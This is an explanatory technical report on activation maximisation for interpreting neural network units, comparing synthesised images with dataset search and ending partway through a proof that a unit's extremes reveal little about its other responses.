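# Activation maximisation for explaining neurons: synthetic inputs, natural inputs and the limits of human inspection

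## What activation maximisation is and what it claims to explain

Activation maximisation is a method for explaining one small part of an artificial neural network. A researcher picks the part, finds the inputs (usually images, sometimes passages of text) that make its output as high as possible, and asks a person what those inputs have in common. If they all show dogs' ears, the obvious interpretation is that this part of the network detects dogs' ears. It is harder to establish whether that interpretation is right and what people can safely use it for.

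### Units, layers and activations

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple steps. In an image classifier the input is a list of numbers giving the colour of every pixel, and the output is a score for each label, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Between the two lie layers, each of which takes the numbers from the layer before it and computes new ones. The basic element of a layer is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and in a very common design outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

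$$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot z + b)$$

Here $z$ is the list of inputs, $w$ the weights, $b$ the constant and $a$ the neuron's activation. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody decides what a neuron in the middle of the network should respond to, so this has to be worked out afterwards. There are also many neurons to explain. AlexNet, an early and much studied image classifier, has 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters, according to *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018).

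AlexNet is a convolutional network, so it applies each filter, a small set of weights, at every position in the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel. Early channels tend to respond to simple things and later ones to complicated things. According to Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short announcement of a longer article with the same title, the channels of GoogLeNet, another image classifier, progress from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

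In this report, a unit is any part of a network that outputs a single number: a neuron, a channel averaged over its positions, or a learned direction (a weighted combination of many neurons).

### The definition, and two ways of approximating it

Write $f(x)$ for the activation of the chosen unit on input $x$. Activation maximisation looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x),$$

the input at which $f$ is largest. The formula needs some limit on $x$, because for many units there would otherwise be no largest value: turn up the contrast and the activation keeps rising. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, who gave the method its name, fixed the overall size of the input, $\|x\| = \rho$. For a unit in the first layer, which (before any cut-off at zero) just computes $w \cdot x$, the answer is then $x^* = \rho\, w / \|w\|$. The most exciting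 image is a picture of the unit's own weights. Deeper in the network no such formula exists and one has to search.

There are two ways to find inputs that strongly activate a unit. Synthesis starts from an input such as random noise and changes it step by step to raise the activation. The result is a synthetic input, and for images this is also called feature visualisation. Dataset search runs the network over a large collection of existing images or texts and keeps those that activate the unit most, its natural exemplars. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the trade-off. Dataset search takes a lot of computation, and the collection may lack the informative images. Synthesis is not limited to a collection, but it needs constraints to keep the images legible, and hand-made constraints can introduce biases.

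A synthetic image can activate a unit much more strongly than the best natural image found. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) tested the output unit for "goldfish" in a copy of AlexNet. The best of 10,000 randomly chosen photographs gave an activation of 30.67, and the best of more than 1.4 million, a picture of a goldfish, gave 40.55. An image generated by their algorithm gave 72.42. The best natural image therefore reached little more than half the activation of the synthetic one, and the unit's maximum may be higher still.

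### From cat neurons to feature visualisation

The idea comes from neuroscience. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They showed the animals light and dark spots and listened to the cells over a loudspeaker. The cells stayed silent until the two inserted a new slide, when, according to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, "the cell went off like a machine gun". The edge of the glass had cast a thin moving shadow, and the cell was responding to a line at that angle, not to the dot on the slide. *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) includes the spots that had failed. Neuroscientists then looked for the "preferred stimulus" of many other cells, relying, according to Xiao and Kreiman, on intuition, earlier studies and luck.

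In an artificial network, researchers can calculate which input strongly activates a unit instead of relying on luck to find it, because the weights are known and the experiment is easy to repeat. Erhan and colleagues tried this on two kinds of network, which they had trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels square. They expected the search to be difficult because the activation of a deep unit is a complicated function that could have many separate peaks, but most of nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern. They reasoned that such a pattern could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". On patches 20 pixels square, however, the search no longer settled on one pattern, and they suspected that the method had worked at first only because the images were so simple.

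Other researchers applied activation maximisation to bigger networks. Qin and colleagues trace its development through Karen Simonyan's group, which maximised the output units of a convolutional classifier, Google, and Jason Yosinski's group, which visualised units in every layer. In 2015, Google's DeepDream program altered photographs to increase the activation of a whole layer at once, which made the look of these images familiar to people with no interest in neural networks. *Feature Visualization* (2017) gave researchers a practical method and pictures for every channel of GoogLeNet.

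### Units that respond to several things

That article also describes a GoogLeNet neuron that responds to cat faces, fox faces and the bodies of cars. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a similar example from language models, a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens or proper names, depending on context. Neurons like these, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that they become more common in the later layers of GoogLeNet, and that neurons in the first layer of neurons in Transformer language models are often extremely polysemantic.

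The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions to put them in. In the simplest model, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out in a survey of the subject, the activations of a layer form a vector

$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i,$$

where $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present in the input and $w_i$ is the direction in which the layer represents it. A neuron is one coordinate of $h$, so it responds to every feature whose direction has some component along that coordinate. When features outnumber neurons their directions have to overlap. The overlap does limited harm as long as most features are absent from most inputs, since two features that share a neuron then seldom turn up together.

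Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron can respond to more than one feature even without crowding, if the feature directions are rotated relative to the neuron axes. For example, two neurons have room for two features with directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which are at right angles, but the first neuron responds equally to either feature.

A polysemantic unit can cause two problems for activation maximisation. Its exemplars may have nothing in common for a person to name, or they may all come from one of the things it responds to, so that the person names that one with confidence and never learns of the others. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give this warning about the common practice of looking at a unit's top nine images.

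This is why many researchers now inspect different units. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network trained on the activations of the main one. In the version that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes, it computes from $h$ a much longer list of numbers,

$$s_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(h - b_d) + b_e\big)_i,$$

and then rebuilds $h$ approximately as $b_d + \sum_i s_i d_i$. ReLU is the rule of keeping positive values and setting the rest to zero. The training favours solutions in which only a few of the $s_i$ are active at once. Each $s_i$ is a latent, and $d_i$ is its direction. The architecture fixes which neurons there are, but the latents are learned, and the hope is that each will correspond to one feature. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as the standard way to study the internals of language models. Activation maximisation carries over without much change: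 *SALVE* (2025) synthesises images for latents just as earlier work did for neurons.

Latents also have problems, since one feature of the network can be split among several of them. More worrying, a latent that is easy to describe may be a poor guide to what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts were frozen during training. A language model wrote and tested descriptions of 200 randomly chosen latents from each, and those from the partly frozen versions were nearly as interpretable.

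### Four claims that a label can make

Someone who looks at a unit's exemplars might label the unit "dogs' ears". That label could mean several different things, and evidence for one meaning is not necessarily evidence for the others.

On the narrow reading, the claim is that no input activates the unit more than dogs' ears do. Activation maximisation measures only this directly, and the goldfish unit shows that even this result depends on which inputs one searches.

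People usually also take the label to describe how the unit responds to ordinary inputs, expecting its activation to be high on everyday photographs that contain dogs' ears and low on others. That is a claim about the whole of $f$, but the method looks only for its maximum, and there is a proof that a maximum reveals little about the rest of a function. For example, in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded from hundreds of neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, trained networks to predict their responses, and searched for the images that excited each neuron most and least. Many neurons fired at a moderate rate by default, with one visual feature raising the rate, a different one lowering it, and a smooth gradation in between. Even an accurate picture of the most exciting input would leave out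 the feature that lowers such a neuron's rate.

A label can also include a claim about which part of an input causes the response. Nguyen and colleagues use the example of a unit whose exemplar shows a bird on a branch, where the unit could be responding to the bird or the branch. *Feature Visualization* argues that synthesis has an advantage here because it tends to separate what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it. In one of the article's examples, a unit seemed at first to detect the tops of dogs' heads. Further synthetic images, some without eyes, suggested fur texture instead, and the natural exemplars included a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur.

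A further claim concerns what the unit does for the network's output, such as whether the classifier uses it when it answers "dog". A set of exemplars doesn't show this. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Google Research, 2018) concedes that the same researchers' earlier work, which produced the 2017 pictures, had not shown how neurons connect to what the network does in practice. Shi and colleagues hold that such a causal claim requires intervening on the feature and measuring how the behaviour changes.

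The distinction matters because the available experiments test different claims. Asking people which of two new photographs will activate a unit more strongly tests how well the label describes the unit's ordinary responses. Covering part of a photograph tests whether people know which parts of it affect the unit's response. Neither experiment tests how the unit contributes to the network's output.

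### What the pictures encourage people to assume

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that pictures of this kind make the step from the narrow claim to the broad ones feel smaller than it is. They list three assumptions that such pictures encourage:

1. that the picture represents the unit's behaviour;
2. that the unit is responsible for a clearly delineated part of the task, or of what the network does;
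3. that the unit's behaviour represents the network's behaviour.

The image that maximises a unit's activation may not represent what the unit detects, as an example from Ferenc Huszár shows. Suppose a unit responds to random noise, like the static on a television. Its "optimal" input may be a plain grey square. If each pixel varies randomly around grey, then grey is the single most probable image, and a unit whose activation tracks that probability peaks there. But in high dimensions, practically no sample lies close to that peak. A typical noise image of 10,000 pixels is about 100 standard deviations away from grey, so the grey square looks nothing like the inputs that the unit detects.

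The evidence on whether units have distinct jobs is more mixed than the paper's general tone suggests. Most of it concerns class selectivity, the extent to which a unit's activation differs between classes of input. Ablation studies, which switch units off and measure the effect, found that highly selective units were no more important to an image classifier than confusing, unselective ones. Switching off a well-known "sentiment neuron" in a language model barely affected how well the model labelled sentiment. But removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones, and when researchers removed many units together, selectivity looked mildly useful. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity and found that they mostly performed as well with less of it, and sometimes better. This is stronger evidence than ablation,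 which can only show what happens to a network that has already learned to rely on the unit. However, class selectivity is a crude property, and a unit that detects curves could matter a good deal without being selective for any class.

They are content for researchers to keep making pictures, but they want a picture to lead to a prediction that could fail. For example, if certain units detect curves and the network needs them, then switching them off should reduce accuracy on round objects, and switching off the more selective units should reduce it more.

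### Faults, and people looking for them

One practical reason to label units is to find faults before a network is used. One such fault is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. For example, someone might tamper with the training data so that a road-sign classifier reads stop signs correctly unless a sign has a small yellow sticker on it, in which case it outputs "speed limit". Another fault is reliance on a spurious correlation, a pattern that goes with a label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. Spurious correlations can arise without any tampering. If nearly all the training photographs of cows have grass in them, the classifier may come to depend on the grass and miss a cow on a beach.

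In manual auditing, people inspect every unit one by one, judging what each detects and whether that is a fault. *DEXTER* (2025), which presents a system for explaining image classifiers, lists discovering biases and spurious correlations as one use for images that maximise a network's features. Searching a dataset of clean photographs cannot reveal the sticker, because no photograph contains one, but synthesis could. With the cows, natural exemplars would be plentiful but would all show a cow on grass, which is the same problem as with the bird and the branch. *DECODE* (2026) puts the typical number of latents in a sparse autoencoder at 16,384 to 262,144 and calls manual inspection at that scale infeasible.

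## How strongly activating images are synthesised and searched for

Synthesis requires the network's weights and a way to tell which changes to an image would raise the activation, but no collection of existing images. The basic method takes few steps. Most later research has tried to make the images readable, and every technique for doing so also affects what the images can show.

### Gradient ascent on the pixels

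A network consists of differentiable steps, so for any image a researcher can calculate how much a unit's activation would rise if a given pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for this, covers every pixel in one backward run through the network. Its output is the gradient of the activation. Training uses the same algorithm to adjust the weights, but in synthesis the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

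1. Start from an image $x_0$ of random noise.
2. Compute the unit's activation on the current image, and the gradient of that activation with respect to the pixels.
3. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, $x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\nabla f(x_t)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small step size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the activation reaches a chosen level or a set number of steps has passed.

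*Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) used about 300 steps per image, which took a few seconds for early layers and a few minutes for deep ones on an ordinary processor. The images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps each.

For output units, one must also choose whether to maximise the class score $S_c$ or the class probability $P_c = \exp S_c / \sum_k \exp S_k$, which the classifier computes from the scores of all classes. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) maximised the score, because one can also raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of the other classes. They tried maximising the probability too, but the pictures were poor. Nguyen and colleagues point out in their 2019 survey that an image that maximises the score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is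 likely to excite the "impala" unit as well, so it may not show what is distinctive about a hartebeest.

### Why unconstrained ascent produces noise

These four steps alone raise the activation but usually produce a useless picture. The same survey includes an image that a copy of AlexNet classifies as a bell pepper but that looks like coloured static to a person. Such images consist of high-frequency patterns, in which light and dark alternate every few pixels.

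According to *Feature Visualization*, an important part of the cause is how convolutional networks shrink an image as it passes through them. Many layers move their filters in jumps of two or more pixels, or keep only the largest value in each small block. Some pixels therefore influence the next layer more than their neighbours do, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Gradient ascent adds that pattern to the image at every step.

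The patterns also resemble adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people hardly notice, although the network's answer changes completely (from "school bus" to "ostrich", for instance). *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks that resist such alterations produce the patterns less often. This suggests that the noise comes partly from the network and not only from the search. Ordinary networks are sensitive to fine patterns that people ignore, so a method that yields readable images has to rule out some images that excite the unit strongly.

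### Penalties on the image

The simplest way of ruling images out is to subtract a penalty:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[f(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

Here $R(x)$ is large for images that look unnatural by some simple standard, and $\lambda$ sets how much activation the researcher will give up to reduce it. Simonyan and colleagues used the squared L2 norm,

$$R_{L2}(x) = \|x\|_2^2 = \sum_i x_i^2,$$

with pixel values measured from the average training image. This discourages extreme colours and so biases the picture towards low contrast. It does little about the noise, because the sum depends on how strong the pixels are and not on how they are arranged.

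Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels instead. Apart from a constant that adjusts for image size and contrast, Mahendran and Vedaldi's version is

$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{v,u,k} \Big[(x_{v,u+1,k} - x_{v,u,k})^2 + (x_{v+1,u,k} - x_{v,u,k})^2\Big]^{\beta/2},$$

where $v$ is the row, $u$ the column and $k$ the colour channel. Take a single row of ten pixels, five of them at $-1$ and five at $+1$. The L2 penalty is 10 in any order. With $\beta = 1$, total variation is 18 if the values alternate and only 2 if all the dark pixels come first.

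The standard total variation penalty, with $\beta = 1$, left isolated spikes when Mahendran and Vedaldi used it to reconstruct images from a network's activations. It penalises the total amount of change and not its abruptness, so a sharp change around one small point adds little to the penalty. Setting $\beta = 2$ removed the spikes but made the image blurrier. Total variation suppresses real edges and fine textures along with the noise, so a unit that detects fine mesh may appear to detect something smoother. Blurring the image after every step has much the same effect. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its strong edges, reduces the problem somewhat.

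### Random shifts and rotations

Another remedy is to move the image slightly before each step. The search then maximises the average activation over many small transformations $\tau$,

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[f(\tau(x))\big],$$

with one random draw of $\tau$ per step standing in for the average. In *Feature Visualization* each step shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. A checkerboard excites the unit only while it lines up with the grid on which the network places its filters, and a shift of one pixel can spoil that. An ear is still an ear after the shift. The bias follows from the same logic: the method weakens any pattern that depends on exact position, size or angle, including one that the unit really does detect.

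Fel and colleagues measured how much random transformations reduce activation in FlexiViT, a vision transformer (a newer design that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another). Synthetic images made using an existing method with its random transformations reached an average class score of 3.2. Without the transformations, they reached 12.4 but looked less like photographs of the class.

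The technique is still commonly used. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies it to directions that correspond to labelled concepts such as "pool table", because optimising those directions without it still often gives high-frequency patterns.

### Fourier coordinates and MACO

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves of light and dark. Each wave has a frequency (how fine it is), a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). Instead of adjusting pixels, *Feature Visualization* adjusts the coefficients $z$ of these waves and converts the result back into an image:

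$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

The weights $w$ are larger for low frequencies, so a step of a given size changes the coarse structure more than the fine detail. The method also removes the usual correlations between colours. These changes alter the path of the search, and so possibly which of many local maxima it reaches, but they don't exclude any image or move the maxima. The article leaves open whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also act as a constraint. In practice they favour coarse structure, because searches run for a limited number of steps.

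Fel and colleagues found that this wasn't enough for newer networks. They used a vision transformer to synthesise images for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, these images had far more high-frequency content than photographs do, unlike images synthesised using older networks.

Their own method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), splits each coefficient into magnitude and phase, $z = r e^{i\varphi}$. It sets the magnitudes to their average over a set of natural photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

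$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[f\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big]$$

MACO optimises the phases because people recognise objects mainly by phase. Since only the phases change, a synthetic image cannot fill up with fine noise, even if such noise would increase the activation. Two random transformations (cropping and added noise) are therefore enough, while the older method used ten or more. MACO also averages the gradients from all steps to find the regions that mattered most, and makes the rest of the image transparent.

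Fel and colleagues tested the synthetic images on six other classifiers. When the images came from a ResNet, a widely used convolutional network, the other classifiers named the intended class 82 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 64 per cent for images made with the older Fourier method. The images therefore contain something that other networks also recognise.

MACO gives every image the frequency content of an average photograph, though individual photographs differ from that average. It therefore cannot produce the best input for a unit that responds to fine, regular stripes. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing what a model has learned, including spurious features, may require images outside the natural spectrum. This is a concern for auditing because someone who plants a backdoor can choose an unnatural trigger.

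### Image generators as priors

A stronger constraint is to let a second network draw the picture. In the method that Nguyen and colleagues describe in their survey, a generator $G$ turns a list of 4,096 numbers, $h$, into an image that looks as if it came from ImageNet. The search changes the list and not the pixels:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big[f(G(h)) - R(h)\big]$$

A small change to $h$ alters the whole picture in a coordinated way, so the result tends to be one coherent object instead of scattered fragments. The images are much more realistic, but it is hard to tell which parts reflect the unit and which reflect the generator's training. They also lacked variety and looked much like the nine photographs that activated each unit most.

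Some newer systems, such as DiffExplainer and DEXTER, search for a text prompt that makes a text-to-image model produce strongly activating images. This restricts the search further, because a prompt may be unable to express a fine visual pattern that has no name. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* reports an experiment that guided an image generator with both a sparse autoencoder latent's activation and a fixed text. As the influence of the text grew, the pictures came to show quite different things while the activation stayed between about 16 and 18, so a high activation alone leaves the content of the image largely undetermined.

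### What the constraints have in common

The same paper offers a single interpretation of all these biases. The image that maximises $f(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $\exp(f(x) - \lambda R(x))$, so the penalty acts as a prior assumption about which images are likely. Penalising total variation amounts to assuming that images consist of flat patches of colour, and the resulting picture mixes that assumption with whatever the unit detects.

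The most probable image can also be very unlike a typical one, as with Huszár's grey square. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) synthesised images for a model that predicts brain activity. For a face-responsive region, the model predicted about four times as much activity from their images as from a photograph of a face. They call such images "super-stimuli" rather than standard examples of what the region responds to.

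The way researchers choose their constraints is a further problem. A later essay, also called *Feature Visualization*, observes that they try many settings and keep those that make the pictures more intelligible. Readable pictures are therefore poor evidence that the network's features are readable. The essay still defends the practice as exploration, provided that nobody treats it as a test. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), which applies the method to a classifier of tissue images, similarly warns that the pictures depend on the layer and the optimisation settings, and that doctors should not read them as faithful reconstructions of how the classifier decides.

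### One unit, several kinds of image

A unit can respond to very different images of the same concept. ImageNet's "grocery store" class includes photographs of rows of fruit and vegetables, a cashier at work, and the front of a shop seen from the car park, and the output unit for the class has to respond to all of them. Plain gradient ascent doesn't specify which kind of image to produce, so different parts of the synthesised image can drift towards different kinds, resulting in a mixture of colours and fragments.

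Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, separate the kinds by starting the search from different places:

1. Collect the images that the unit should respond to. For an output unit, these are the roughly 1,300 training photographs of its class.
2. Record the activations of a late layer for each photograph, a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. Compress the lists to 50 numbers each and then to two, so that every photograph becomes a point on a map with similar photographs close together.
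4. Divide the map into ten clusters.
5. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and begin gradient ascent from that blurred average instead of from noise.

The grocery-store unit then yields separate pictures of produce and of a storefront. The network classified some of these pictures primarily as "custard apple" or "fig", which is reasonable because many photographs in the grocery-store class show little except fruit. The method also works for units in the middle of the network. For these, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune collected the 1,000 images or patches, out of 50,000, that activated each unit most.

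Because the clusters come from a dataset, this method cannot reveal a kind of input that the dataset lacks. It also produces ten pictures whether the unit has two kinds of input or twenty. *Feature Visualization* describes an alternative that needs no dataset: synthesise several images at once and add a term that rewards them for being different. For each image $a$ one computes a matrix $G_a$ recording which channels are active in the same places, and the extra term is

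$$C = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\|\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\|\,\|\mathrm{vec}(G_b)\|},$$

which is highest when the images have dissimilar textures. For one unit this produced several types of ball. The pressure to differ can also add things that have nothing to do with the unit, such as stray eyes, and it doesn't separate footballs from golf balls as cleanly as a set of photographs would.

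### Searching a dataset

Dataset search uses a corpus of images, often the network's own training or validation set. The researcher runs the network on every image and records each unit's activation, taking the average or maximum over positions if the unit is a channel. For each unit, the researcher then ranks the images by activation and keeps the top $k$, commonly nine. One pass over the corpus is enough for every unit, because running the network on an image computes all their activations.

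The top images often include areas outside the part of the image that the unit receives as input. According to Mahendran and Vedaldi's figures for AlexNet, a unit in the first convolutional layer depends on a square 11 pixels wide, one in the third layer on a square 99 pixels wide and one in the fifth on a square 163 pixels wide, so it makes sense to crop each image to the region that produced the high activation. Alternatively, one can cut the images into patches first, enlarge the patches and rank them, keeping at most one per image so that a single photograph doesn't fill the list.

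A heatmap narrows down the cause of an activation further. The simplest kind uses the same gradient as synthesis, but computes it only once, for a real photograph. Each pixel is coloured by the size of its gradient, which shows where a small change would affect the activation most. Simonyan and colleagues introduced such maps for class scores, and *SALVE* adapts them to sparse autoencoder latents. On a photograph of a golf ball, its maps showed one latent responding to the whole ball, another to its dimpled surface and two more to parts of the club.

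Dataset search can also show images that excite the unit moderately or hardly at all, whereas synthesis normally gives only an extreme. The main weakness of dataset search is still that it can't find inputs missing from the corpus, like the sticker on the stop sign, however many images it lists.

When two features occur together, like the cow and the grass, cropping and heatmaps help show which one activates the neuron if they are in different places, but not if they share the same pixels, as the colour and texture of fur do. A more varied corpus helps more. One latent in *SALVE* had both churches and old petrol pumps among its top images. These have little in common except a tall, narrow shape, so "tower" is a plausible label. If the top images had shown only churches, a reader could just as well have chosen "church".

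The choice of cut-off also affects which images are selected. *A Distributional View* analyses the effect of keeping every image above some activation level. For a rare feature, most of these images lie only just above the level, so a small change in it can change much of the set. Keeping only the very highest-activating images leaves a few extreme cases to represent everything the unit responds to.

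### Matching and sampling distributions

Since 2025, several methods have combined synthesis with search. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) starts from reference images, either photographs of a class or the patches that excite a unit most. It then synthesises an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the reference images, rather than maximising the unit's activation.

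For one channel, VITAL sorts the activations at all $n$ positions of the synthetic image from lowest to highest, $z_{(1)} \le \dots \le z_{(n)}$, and does the same for the reference images to get $z'_{(1)} \le \dots \le z'_{(n)}$, averaged over the images. It then reduces

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_{(i)} - z'_{(i)}\big)^2,$$

added up over channels and layers. An image with forty dogs' eyes has too many high activations in the eye channel, so its sorted list doesn't match and the repetition disappears. For units inside the network, VITAL first multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the chosen unit. If the unit detects animals' ears, this keeps the grass behind the animals out of the picture.

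Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL's images with CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. For class images from a ResNet-50, CLIP identified the class in 67 per cent of VITAL's images, 13 per cent of MACO's and 69 per cent of real photographs. These figures show that VITAL's images look like the class, but not that the classifier relies on what the images contain. A clear picture of a cow would score well even if the classifier were using the grass. VITAL's output is perhaps best seen as a synthetic summary of natural exemplars, and it inherits the gaps in its reference images.

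*A Distributional View* keeps the activation in the objective but replaces the single best image with a sample of good ones. Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of natural images. The method draws from

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)}}{Z(\beta)},$$

where $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 0$ this gives ordinary images, and as $\beta$ grows it favours those that excite the unit. At $\beta = 1$, an image with activation 5 becomes about 148 times as likely, relative to an equally natural image with activation 0, as it was before. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

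The distribution of natural images, $p(x)$, has no known formula, so the method uses a diffusion model to approximate it. A diffusion model generates an image by starting with noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, the method estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of the unit's activation on that estimate, and adjusts the current image slightly to increase the activation.

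The paper tests this on 100 randomly chosen latents of DINOv3, a recent vision network. Average activations were 16.2 for the new method, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer. Four human raters scored how clearly the images shared a meaning, giving the new method 2.9 out of 4 and the other two 1.9 and 2.0. This comparison is fairer than most because the activations are similar, but the raters judged whether a meaning was clear, not whether it was correct. The new method is slower than MACO and uses more memory. It also returns to using a learned generator, and the paper acknowledges that a prior of natural images can hide unnatural evidence that the network uses.

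### Visualising sparse autoencoder latents

To synthesise an image for an autoencoder latent, one also passes the gradient through the encoder. In *SALVE*, the image synthesised for one latent of an image classifier began as noise, then developed circular shapes and finally the dimpled texture of golf balls.

How much latents help seems to depend on the type of network. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, found the six units that contributed most to a classifier's answer on a photograph, used MACO to synthesise an image that excited all six, and checked whether the classifier gave that image the same label. In a ResNet-50, the labels matched for 92 per cent of images when the units were neurons and 83 per cent when they were autoencoder latents. In a vision transformer, the figures were 11 and 99 per cent. Apparently,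 a picture of a few important neurons in a transformer can leave out most of what led to the answer.

In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) extended synthesis to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. A unit in such a model may respond to different things early and late in the removal of noise, so they visualised each unit at up to three stages where it was most active. They ran 100 steps of ascent on the model's compressed form of the image, which took about a minute per unit.

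Ordinary channels gave mixtures of fur, paws and feathers, or noise, although one reached an activation of 14.3 against a normal range of 3 to 5. Several latents gave recognisable pictures, such as human figures and roses. One latent produced diagonal strokes. Its natural exemplars had no object in common, and their shared diagonal layout was hard to notice without the synthetic image. Dataset search alone might not have revealed this pattern.

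These results are less conclusive than they look. The search produced only noise unless it started from an image the model had generated with the chosen unit artificially turned up, so some of the content of the final images may come from that starting image. The settings were also adjusted by eye and differed between channels and latents, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference in results to the autoencoder.

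### The two routes compared

The computation required depends on how many units one wants to explain. Görgün and colleagues report that a MACO image takes 23 to 28 seconds to synthesise, and a VITAL image of a unit inside the network takes two to three minutes. At 25 seconds each, synthesising one image for every latent in an autoencoder with 16,384 latents would take nearly five days on one machine. Searching a dataset takes a lot of computation at first, but each further unit adds almost none.

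| | Synthesis | Dataset search |
|---|---|---|
| **Realism** | Ranges from unreadable noise to nearly photographic images; the more realistic the image, the more of it may come from the constraint or generator | Real images, though crops can be hard to recognise |
| **Coverage** | Can reach inputs that no corpus contains, unless the constraint excludes them; usually shows one extreme per run | Limited to the corpus; can show several kinds of input, and weak as well as strong activations |
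| **Control** | The researcher can ask for variety, combine units or change the starting image, but the settings affect the result | The researcher chooses the corpus and the cut-off; crops and heatmaps help to separate features that occur together |
| **Cost** | Seconds to minutes of computing for every picture | One long pass over the corpus for all units together |

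## Mathematical results: what a maximum reveals about a unit

Synthesis and dataset search both return inputs that activate a unit strongly, but someone who labels the unit usually wants to know how it responds to other inputs too. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proved that, in general, even a person who knew exactly where a unit's activation is highest and lowest, and its value at both places, could not guarantee better predictions for other inputs than someone who always guesses the value halfway between the two.

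### The midpoint bound

Scale pixel values and activations to run from 0 to 1. A unit is then a function $f$ from $[0,1]^d$ to $[0,1]$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. A perfect version of activation maximisation, run once upwards and once downwards, would return four facts,

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\; x_{\max},\; f_{\min},\; f_{\max}),$$

which are the inputs with the lowest and highest activation, and the activations themselves. Geirhos and colleagues call any fixed rule that turns these facts into a predicted activation for every possible input a decoder, $D$. It could be a formula, a program or a person looking at the two pictures, since the proof assumes nothing about how it works. The decoder's error is the largest gap between prediction and truth over all inputs.

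One decoder needs no pictures at all. It predicts $(f_{\min}+f_{\max})/2$ for every input, and because no activation lies outside the range, its error is never more than $(f_{\max}-f_{\min})/2$. The theorem is that nothing beats this. For any decoder and any unit $f$, there is another unit $f'$ with the same four facts for which

$$\big\|f' - D(\Phi(f'))\big\|_\infty \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

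The proof compares two functions that share the four facts. A decoder receives only those facts, so it makes the same predictions for both functions. If the functions differ by an amount $g$ at some input, the prediction there must be wrong by at least $g/2$ for at least one of them. Very simple functions can have the same extremes and still differ somewhere by the whole range, which completes the proof.

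### Two units with the same extremes

Let the input be a single number between 0 and 1, and consider

$$f_1(x) = \begin{cases} x/99 & \text{if } x \le 0.99,\\ 0.01 + 99\,(x-0.99) & \text{if } x > 0.99,\end{cases} \qquad f_2(x) = 1 - f_1(1-x).$$

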